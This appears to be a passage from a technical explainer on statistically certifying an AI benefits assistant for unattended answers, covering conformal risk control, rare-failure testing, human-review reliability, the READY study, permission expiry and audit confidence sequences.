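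$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R + \frac{B_{\max}}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\hat R$ is the average loss on $n$ marked cases and $B_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss. The expected loss on the next case is then at most $\alpha$. For the assistant, the loss could be 1 for giving a wrong answer and 0 for giving a right answer or declining. With $W$ wrong answers given among 300 marked calculations, the condition becomes $(W+1)/301 \le \alpha$.

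At a target of 10%, the 0.70 threshold passes, since 29/301 is 9.6%. But 13.3% of the answers given at that threshold were wrong. The method divides the wrong answers by all queries, including those the assistant declined, whereas the cost requirement concerns only the answers it gives. If the employer gains £5 from each correct answer and loses £45 on each wrong one, it would lose an average of about £1.67 per answer at this threshold.

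The 10% is an average over repeated draws of the marked cases as well as over new queries, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out. One sample can therefore produce a threshold with a higher risk. When Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to finding growths in medical images, with a target of 10%, the share of growth pixels it missed averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many splits must have been above the target. Learn then test limits how often the threshold's risk exceeds the target, which makes it more suitable for granting a single permission.

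Conformal risk control also requires a loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. The error rate among answers given can break this condition, because raising the threshold may remove more right answers than wrong ones. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to such losses. The learn-then-test method doesn't need the condition.

Both methods assume that the marked cases represent the queries to come. In Kotte's experiments, a fixed threshold moved from one dataset to another missed the error target in 14 of 16 transfers. These were difficult cases in which the system's error rate was already above the target before it declined anything.

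### Passing by answering almost nothing

Conformal risk control assumes that the most cautious action always meets the target, as *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) states explicitly. For a question-answering system, that action is to decline every query. The system then gives no wrong answers, so it satisfies any limit on the share of queries it gets wrong.

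Zhenpeng Li reports a similar case in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026). Six language models labelled network alerts with the type of attack, and a conformal rule sent uncertain alerts to human analysts. The target was that at most 5% of all alerts should receive a wrong automatic label. On one dataset, Gemma-2 9B met the target, with wrong automatic labels on 3.6% of all alerts. But it labelled only 9.9% of the alerts automatically, and 36.3% of those labels were wrong.

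The figures are connected by a simple identity:

$$\text{wrong share of all cases} = \text{share automated} \times \text{error rate among automated cases}$$

A system that automated 5% of cases and got all of them wrong would still meet the 5% target. Zhenpeng Li therefore adds a minimum share of cases, $\rho$, that the system must automate. The error rate among automated cases is then at most $\alpha/\rho$, which is 10% when $\alpha$ is 5% and $\rho$ is 50%. This is the same limit the benefits employer needs. Sixteen of the 18 combinations of model and dataset met both conditions when a lower bound was used for the share automated.

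An earlier version of the paper reported a more extreme case, in which a conventional machine-learning model automated nothing. That result didn't recur in 20 retrainings, and the paper retracts it. The Gemma result doesn't depend on it.

A system can also appear to improve because the definition of a correct answer has loosened. The paper divides a model's errors into those that reach users, those that are routed to people instead, and those that a broader definition counts as correct. If the benefits specialists began accepting answers that named the right policy but gave the wrong amount, the reported error rate would fall even though employees received the same answers.

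The benefits rule limits the error rate among the answers given, so the assistant can't pass by answering only a few queries if it answers them badly. It could still pass by answering only a few queries well, which would make it nearly useless. The evaluator should therefore report that look-ups make up 40% of queries, with a lower bound of about 36%, so that the employer knows how much work the permission saves.

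### Rare, severe failures

The evaluator tests separately for rare, costly mistakes, such as wrong answers about life cover during unpaid leave.

If the true failure rate is $\varepsilon$ and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $N$ cases is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, she needs enough cases to make that chance at most 5%:

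$$0.99^N \le 0.05, \qquad N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

So she needs 299 failure-free cases. The rule of three approximates the upper bound as $3/N$. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) uses this rule to decide when to stop collecting conversations and credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983).

The 299 assumes perfect marking. If the judge catches only a share $c$ of failures, the rate at which it finds them is $c\varepsilon$, and a clean result is weaker evidence:

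| Share of failures the marker catches | Failure-free cases needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 299 |
| 60% | 498 |
| 20% | 1,497 |

The benefits judge caught 60% of wrong answers overall, but its catch rate on severe mistakes could be quite different. The 20% row is close to the release check in *Catching One in Five*, which found about 18% of recurring faults. The table also treats the catch rate as known. Using the benefits judge's lower bound of about 52% raises the 498 cases to about 575. People must also check every answer the judge rejects, because it wrongly rejects about 3% of correct ones, or about 15 in 498 cases.

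If one failure turns up, the evaluator can't make up for it by testing until she gets another 299 clean cases in a row. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 cases with perfect marking, and she must choose it before she starts. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses an upper bound on the chance that the next case will show a kind of failure nobody has seen before. The bound remains valid however often the evaluator looks at the results.

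A small sample with no failures is weak evidence of a low failure rate. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) examines a rule that lets an AI agent act unattended after ten clean approvals by a person. Ten clean trials can't rule out a failure rate of 26%. The trials also took place under human review, and the failure rate may be different without it.

Even 299 cases without a failure can't distinguish between two very low failure rates. By the comparison in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), that result is about 4.5 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.015 times as likely at one in 20,000 as at one in 10,000. A single observed failure would be about twice as likely at one in 10,000 as at one in 20,000.

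A failure rate below 1% may not be low enough. If a wrong answer about life cover costs £5,000 and a right one saves £5, the cost formula requires an accuracy of 99.9%. Showing that would take 2,995 failure-free cases with perfect marking.

### From one answer to thousands

A failure rate that looks small for one answer can make failures almost certain over a year. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. If 0.5% of actions fail, 1,000 actions will produce five failures on average. The chance of at least one is

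$$1 - 0.995^{1000} \approx 99.3\%$$

The 99.3% holds only if failures are independent, but the expected number of failures is the same either way. Failures that share a cause, such as a misread clause, come in groups. This makes a year without failures more likely, but a year that has any will have more of them on average.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a system in use often receives orders of magnitude more queries than its test contained. A test can therefore miss failures that will appear in use, even if its queries are perfectly representative. To be 95% confident that the chance of any failure in the next 10,000 actions is at most 5%, the evaluator would need about 584,000 failure-free cases, or roughly 58 for every future action. Few employers could test that many cases, so they usually have to decide how many failures they can accept.

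For ordinary look-ups, the employer can accept quite a few wrong answers. If employees send 4,000 queries a year, the assistant will get about 180 wrong at its estimated accuracy and about 310 at the lower bound, and the savings on the other answers more than cover the cost. For life cover, if employees ask 100 times a year and the employer will accept one wrong answer in ten years, the failure rate must be at most one in 1,000. Collecting the 2,995 clean cases needed to show this from real queries would take 30 years. The evaluator could write test questions instead, but for 100 queries a year it would be cheaper to have the benefits team answer them.

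## Adding human review and renewing the decision

The benefits assistant may now answer routine look-ups unattended, while people handle the other 60% of queries. Whether employees get correct answers therefore depends on those people as well as the assistant. So we now need to bound the share of all queries that end with a correct answer, which we call reliability, instead of the assistant's accuracy.

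### Reliability with people involved

Let $c$ be the share of queries the assistant answers unattended, $a$ its accuracy on them, and $h$ the share of the remaining queries that people resolve correctly. Then

$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,h$$

Suppose the people succeed 95% of the time. With the estimated accuracy on look-ups, reliability is 0.40 × 95.5% + 0.60 × 95% = 95.2%. With the lower bound of 92.2% for look-ups, reliability falls to 93.9%.

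| People's success rate | Reliability, using the estimate for look-ups | Reliability, using the lower bound for look-ups |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86.2% | 84.9% |
| 90% | 92.2% | 90.9% |
| 95% | 95.2% | 93.9% |
| 100% | 98.2% | 96.9% |

A one-point change in the people's success rate moves reliability by 0.6 points, while a one-point change in look-up accuracy moves it by only 0.4. So it would be odd to measure the assistant with 2,000 test answers but guess the people's success rate.

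The last column is a proper lower bound only if the people's rate is known exactly. If a second specialist checked 200 of their answers and passed 190, the lower bound on that rate would be about 91.7%. Using both lower bounds gives a reliability of 91.9%.

### Measuring the reviewers

The evaluator has to measure the reviewers' success rate on the queries they will actually receive. Suppose each reviewer sees the assistant's draft, leaves 99% of right drafts right, and corrects 70% of wrong ones (both figures are invented). If a share $\theta$ of the drafts is right, the reviewers' success rate is

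$$h = 0.99\,\theta + 0.70\,(1-\theta)$$

This gives 97.7% on look-ups, 91.6% on calculations and 80.4% on exceptions. On a random sample of the test answers, 70% of which are look-ups, the reviewers would score 94.8%, close to the 95% assumed above. But in use they would receive only calculations and exceptions, on which they would score 86.9%. Reliability would then be 90.4%, or 89.0% with the lower bound for look-ups.

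It may be optimistic to assume that reviewers correct 70% of wrong drafts. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were staged, so these rates don't carry over to benefits specialists, but the drop is a good reason to measure how often reviewers correct wrong drafts.

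Review can lower accuracy if the reviewers do worse than the system on the cases they receive. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) calculates the break-even point for a model that classifies days by whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. The model was already right on 93.05% of the days sent to review, so reviewers had to be right more often than that to raise accuracy. Simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while those who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. The benefits reviewers are right much more often than the system on calculations and exceptions, where its drafts are right only 75% and 36% of the time.

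An error that a reviewer misses can also go uncaught because no later check follows. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated AI checks on payments in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. One policy combined the AI checks with ordinary review of cases the AI hadn't flagged. Flagged cases received no further check, so an error the reviewer missed stayed in the payment. Under this policy, 27 jurisdictions met the error target when reviewers corrected every real error the AI flagged, and 24 met it when reviewers corrected 60% of those errors.

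### Review the draft or start from scratch

A query the assistant can't answer unattended can go to a specialist with or without the assistant's draft. The draft saves time, but a wrong draft may mislead the specialist.

On the earlier figures, a wrong answer in place of a right one costs the employer £50 (£45 to correct it and £5 in lost savings). Suppose reviewing a draft costs £2 of a specialist's time instead of £5, and specialists working without a draft are right 97% of the time.

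- On calculations, review is right 91.6% of the time. The 5.4 points of lost accuracy cost £2.68 per query, slightly less than the £3 saved, so review is just worth it.
- On exceptions, review is right 80.4% of the time. The lost accuracy costs £8.32 per query, so the assistant should hand these over without a draft.
- On look-ups, review would raise accuracy from 95.5% to 97.7%. That is worth £1.09 per query, less than the £2 it costs.

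With these three permissions, estimated reliability is 94.5%. The decision on calculations would change if reviewers corrected 65% of wrong drafts instead of 70%.

### Choosing what to review: the READY study

A confidence threshold like the one in the previous section can also determine which answers people review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues tested this in September 2026. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, a method developed at Scale AI.

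The researchers gave 16 AI systems the same 750 clinical-audit cases. In each case, the system searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It returned one of four verdicts (yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous) with a confidence percentage. Verdicts with confidence below a threshold would go to a clinician.

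The researchers split the cases at random into two halves of 375. On the first half, they chose for each system the threshold that needed the least review while keeping estimated reliability at least five points above the target. They then froze the threshold and applied it to the second half. A system qualified if the 95% lower bound on its reliability there reached the target. The table shows five of the systems at a target of 76%:

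| System | Accuracy without review | Share reviewed | Reliability | Lower bound | Minimum reviewer success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | none |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

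Fifteen of the 16 systems qualified, though Gemini-3.1-Pro did so only by sending every case to a clinician. It used so few different confidence values that no threshold for sending only some of the cases met the target on the first half.

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. Given one right and one wrong verdict, its confidence was higher for the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4.

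The size of that gap depends on the target and on what counts as correct. At a target of 80%, the two systems needed review rates of 41.6% and 59.2%. When a correct verdict also had to be free of serious faults in the investigation, they needed 41.6% and 46.9% at the 76% target. The available thresholds also affect how much review a system needs. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 had the same accuracy, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to correctness, but Qwen needed 61.9% review and MiniMax 33.9% because Qwen's nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points.

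No clinician reviewed any of these cases. The researchers assumed that reviewers would correctly resolve 90% of whatever cases they received, but warn that a threshold may send reviewers the harder ones. Lowering the assumed rate to 80% raised the share of cases needing review from 53% to 76%, averaged over all 16 systems and 31 targets. The authors all work at Scale AI, so tests by outsiders, with real reviewers, would be especially useful.

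Because of this assumption, the study reports the minimum reviewer success rate at which each system would still qualify. If $a_{\text{low}}$ is the lower bound on accuracy among the unreviewed cases and $Y$ is the target, then

$$h_{\min} = \frac{Y - c\,a_{\text{low}}}{1-c}$$

For Sonnet 5 to pass, reviewers must be right at least (0.76 − 0.704 × 0.795)/0.296, or 67.7%, of the time. For GPT-5.6-Luna, they must be right 89.0% of the time, so it would fail if the assumed 90% were slightly too high. GLM-5.2 would fail even with perfect reviewers, because they would see so few of its cases.

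An employer can check its reviewers against this figure. If the benefits employer wanted 90% reliability overall, with only look-ups answered unattended, reviewers would need to score at least (0.90 − 0.40 × 0.922)/0.60, or 88.5%, on the queries they receive. Reviewers who score 95% on a sample of test answers appear to pass, but they score 86.9% on the queries they receive, which is too low.

### Why a failed system needs new cases

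READY doesn't allow anyone to adjust a threshold after seeing the results on the second half. Requiring a margin of 7.5 points instead of five on the first half would have qualified GLM-5.2 and raised its review share to 32.0%. But someone who chose that margin because GLM-5.2 had failed would be using the second half to tune the system, and GLM-5.2's lower bound would then have the same problem as the bound for the best of several versions. GLM-5.2 therefore remains unqualified under READY until the changed threshold passes on new cases.

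The five-point margin guards against the same kind of luck on the first half. A threshold that only just reaches the target there has probably benefited from chance. With the margin, 95% of the combinations of system and target qualified on the second half, compared with 46% without it.

Splitting the data leaves fewer cases for the final bound. In the earlier example with 300 marked calculations, the 0.90 threshold passed with five wrong answers out of 120. If the evaluator had used half of the marks to choose the threshold, about 60 answers would have remained to test it. Two wrong answers out of 60 would give a p-value of 0.053, just above the 5% level needed to pass. If she has few marks, she may do better to use them all for fixed-sequence testing of a short list of thresholds. A split is safer when she wants to try many rules or can't say in advance which ones.

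### When a permission ends

The evidence for a permission comes from a particular release, judge, group of reviewers and period. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists some of the ways conditions in use can depart from those of the test: users adapt to earlier answers, the documents the system retrieves change, and suppliers update models. The employer should state in the permission which events will end it.

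| Event | What is out of date | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| New model, prompt, tool or source document | The assistant's accuracy and possibly the judge's error rates | Reruns the test with fresh human marks |
| New judge, or new instructions for it | The judge's error rates | Has the new judge mark the saved answers and compares its verdicts with the human marks |
| Shift in the query mix | The deployment shares and the reviewers' success rate | Samples the logs again and tests any new kinds of query |
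| New reviewers, or much more work for them | The reviewers' success rate | Measures it again |
| Failed audit | The accuracy estimate | Looks for the cause and retests |
| New costs | The required accuracy | Recalculates from the existing results |

The table partly follows READY, which distinguishes changes that need only a new calculation from those that need new answers. Chatrath and colleagues leave the design of live monitoring to later work.

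A new judge doesn't make the assistant's answers worse, so a bound the evaluator calculated with the old judge still holds. But she can't use the new judge's verdicts until she knows its error rates. A permission that depends on the judge checking live answers should therefore end when the judge changes.

A shift in the mix of queries can change the specialists' workload as well as the averages. If exceptions double while other queries stay the same, the bound for look-ups doesn't change, because it doesn't depend on the deployment shares. But the specialists' workload rises by 42%, from 60 queries to 85 for every 100 that employees used to send. Hurried reviewers will probably miss more wrong drafts.

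When a permission ends, look-ups should go back to human review until the new test is complete. The employer should also set an end date. The benefits claim covers January to June 2027, so the permission should expire in June even if nothing seems to have changed.

### Auditing live answers

Some changes will go unnoticed unless people check live answers, including those the judge accepts. Of 1,000 look-ups at the estimated accuracy, about 45 are wrong, and the judge accepts about 13 of those. After a change, the judge could accept a much larger proportion of the wrong answers. If the parental leave allowance goes up in March and nobody updates the documents that the assistant and the judge both use, the judge will accept every outdated answer. Specialists who check only the rejected answers would see nothing unusual.

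The evaluator should instead select answers at random, with probabilities she sets in advance. She might send specialists 10% of the accepted look-ups and 40% of the rejected ones, without showing them the verdict. Each accepted answer they mark then represents 10 answers, and each rejected one represents 2.5. Out of 1,000 look-ups, they would mark about 94 accepted answers and 24 rejected ones. If they found 1 and 13 wrong answers respectively, the estimated number of wrong answers would be

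$$1 \times 10 + 13 \times 2.5 = 42.5$$

and the estimated accuracy 95.8%. One more wrong answer among the accepted ones would lower that by a full point, so a single month's audit gives only a rough figure.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, November 2026) gives a rule for setting these probabilities. If $m$ is the chance that an answer with a given verdict is right, the audit probability should be proportional to $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, with a minimum for every answer. For look-ups, the square root is 0.12 for accepted answers and 0.50 for rejected ones, which is why the example audits rejected answers four times as often. The minimum protects against a judge whose verdicts have become less reliable than the evaluator thinks.

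Their estimator has the same form as the EIF estimator, a prediction plus a correction from human marks, but it allows unequal audit probabilities. For each live answer $i$, it takes

$$m_i + \frac{A_i}{\varphi_i}\,(y_i - m_i)$$

where $\varphi_i$ is the audit probability, $A_i$ is 1 if specialists marked the answer and 0 if they didn't, and $y_i$ is their mark. The average over all live answers is correct on average even if the predictions $m_i$ are poor, provided that no prediction uses the answer's own mark. What makes this work is that the evaluator chose the audit probabilities and so knows them exactly.

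Ameur and colleagues simulated four AI agents whose actions affected how often the judge erred, and compared random audits to reusing the judge's error rates. Correcting all four agents' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity gave average errors of up to 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 runs. With random audits, the average error stayed below 0.3 points for every agent, and the 95% intervals contained the true success rate about 94% to 95% of the time.

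In another simulation, the judge's error rates varied across 48 kinds of task attempt. When the rates for each kind were estimated from 4,800 marked attempts, the estimated success rate was off by an average of 7.7 percentage points, partly because many kinds had too few marked attempts. Auditing a random 12% of the new attempts reduced the average error to about 2 points. The paper's main results come from partly synthetic data, and according to the paper, tests on real agents with live judges are still needed.

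### Checking the results more than once

An ordinary 95% bound is valid for only one planned look at the results, but an evaluator who audits every month will look every month. If she calculated a new bound each month from that month's marks alone, and accuracy never changed, the chance that at least one of twelve bounds was above the true accuracy would be $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%. Adding each month's marks to the earlier ones makes successive bounds similar, so the risk grows more slowly, but with enough looks an error still becomes almost certain.

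*Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) measured how repeatedly checking results affects leaderboards. In simulations of six equally good models, the standard methods wrongly found differences between some of them in fewer than 4% of runs with a single planned check, but in 30% to 51% of runs with 200 checks. A method designed for repeated checks made this error in 1.6% of runs.

If the evaluator knows how many times she will check the results, she can divide the 5% error allowance among the checks. Suppose specialists have marked 300 random look-ups and passed 286. The ordinary lower bound on accuracy would be 92.8%. Dividing the 5% among twelve planned checks lowers the bound to 91.1%, which is still above the required 90%.

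A confidence sequence removes the need to plan the looks. It is a series of intervals, one after each mark, constructed so that the chance that any of them ever misses the true value is at most 5%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple version that divides the error probability $\delta$ over every possible sample size. After $n$ marks, the interval extends on each side of the estimate by

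$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

With 1,000 marks and $\delta$ = 5%, this is 9.5 points. An ordinary 95% interval around 95.5% would extend only about 1.3 points on each side, so this version is safe but too wide for most decisions about the benefits assistant.

Ameur and colleagues use a more efficient method based on betting. In a one-sided version, for example, the evaluator starts with a score of 1 and has specialists mark randomly chosen look-ups. She multiplies the score by 2.8 for each wrong answer and by 0.8 for each right one. If exactly 10% of answers are wrong, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, and it is lower if fewer are wrong. So if accuracy stays at 90% or more, the score does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. She can therefore check the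 score after every mark and withdraw the permission when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever withdrawing it wrongly.

The multipliers are $1 + \lambda(\text{wrong} - 0.10)$, where "wrong" is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, and $\lambda$, the size of the bet, is 2. If accuracy is 75%, the score reaches 20 after about 40 marks on average. If it is 85%, bets this large tend to shrink the score. A $\lambda$ of about 0.56 works better in that case but needs about 260 marks. Ameur and colleagues average the scores from several values of $\lambda$, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess how large the drop will be. To get a full confidence sequence, they calculate a score for every possible accuracy and keep the accuracies whose scores are below 20.

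They tested this on 200 simulated streams of up to 3,000 task attempts, checking the interval after every attempt. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true success rate at every check in only 53.5% of the streams, while the confidence sequence did so in 99.5%. Its intervals were wider on average at the last check because they are designed to allow checking at any time.

The guarantee requires stable accuracy and covers one unchanged system on independently drawn tasks, so a new release needs a new sequence. The betting score is also slow to reveal a drop in accuracy after a long run of good answers, because it falls close to zero during the run and takes a long time to rise again. The evaluator could restart the score at 1 every quarter and withdraw the permission at 80 instead of 20, which divides the 5% among four quarters.

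At 1,000 look-ups a quarter, a 10% audit supplies 100 marks. That is usually enough to detect a fall to 75% near the start of the quarter, which takes about 55 marks with the higher limit. Detecting a fall to 85% would take about 375 marks, or £1,875 a quarter at £5 each. If unnoticed, that fall would cost the employer about £2,500 a quarter. Unless such a fall seems likely, it is probably cheaper to audit 10% and accept that a small decline may go unnoticed until the permission expires and the evaluator tests the assistant again.
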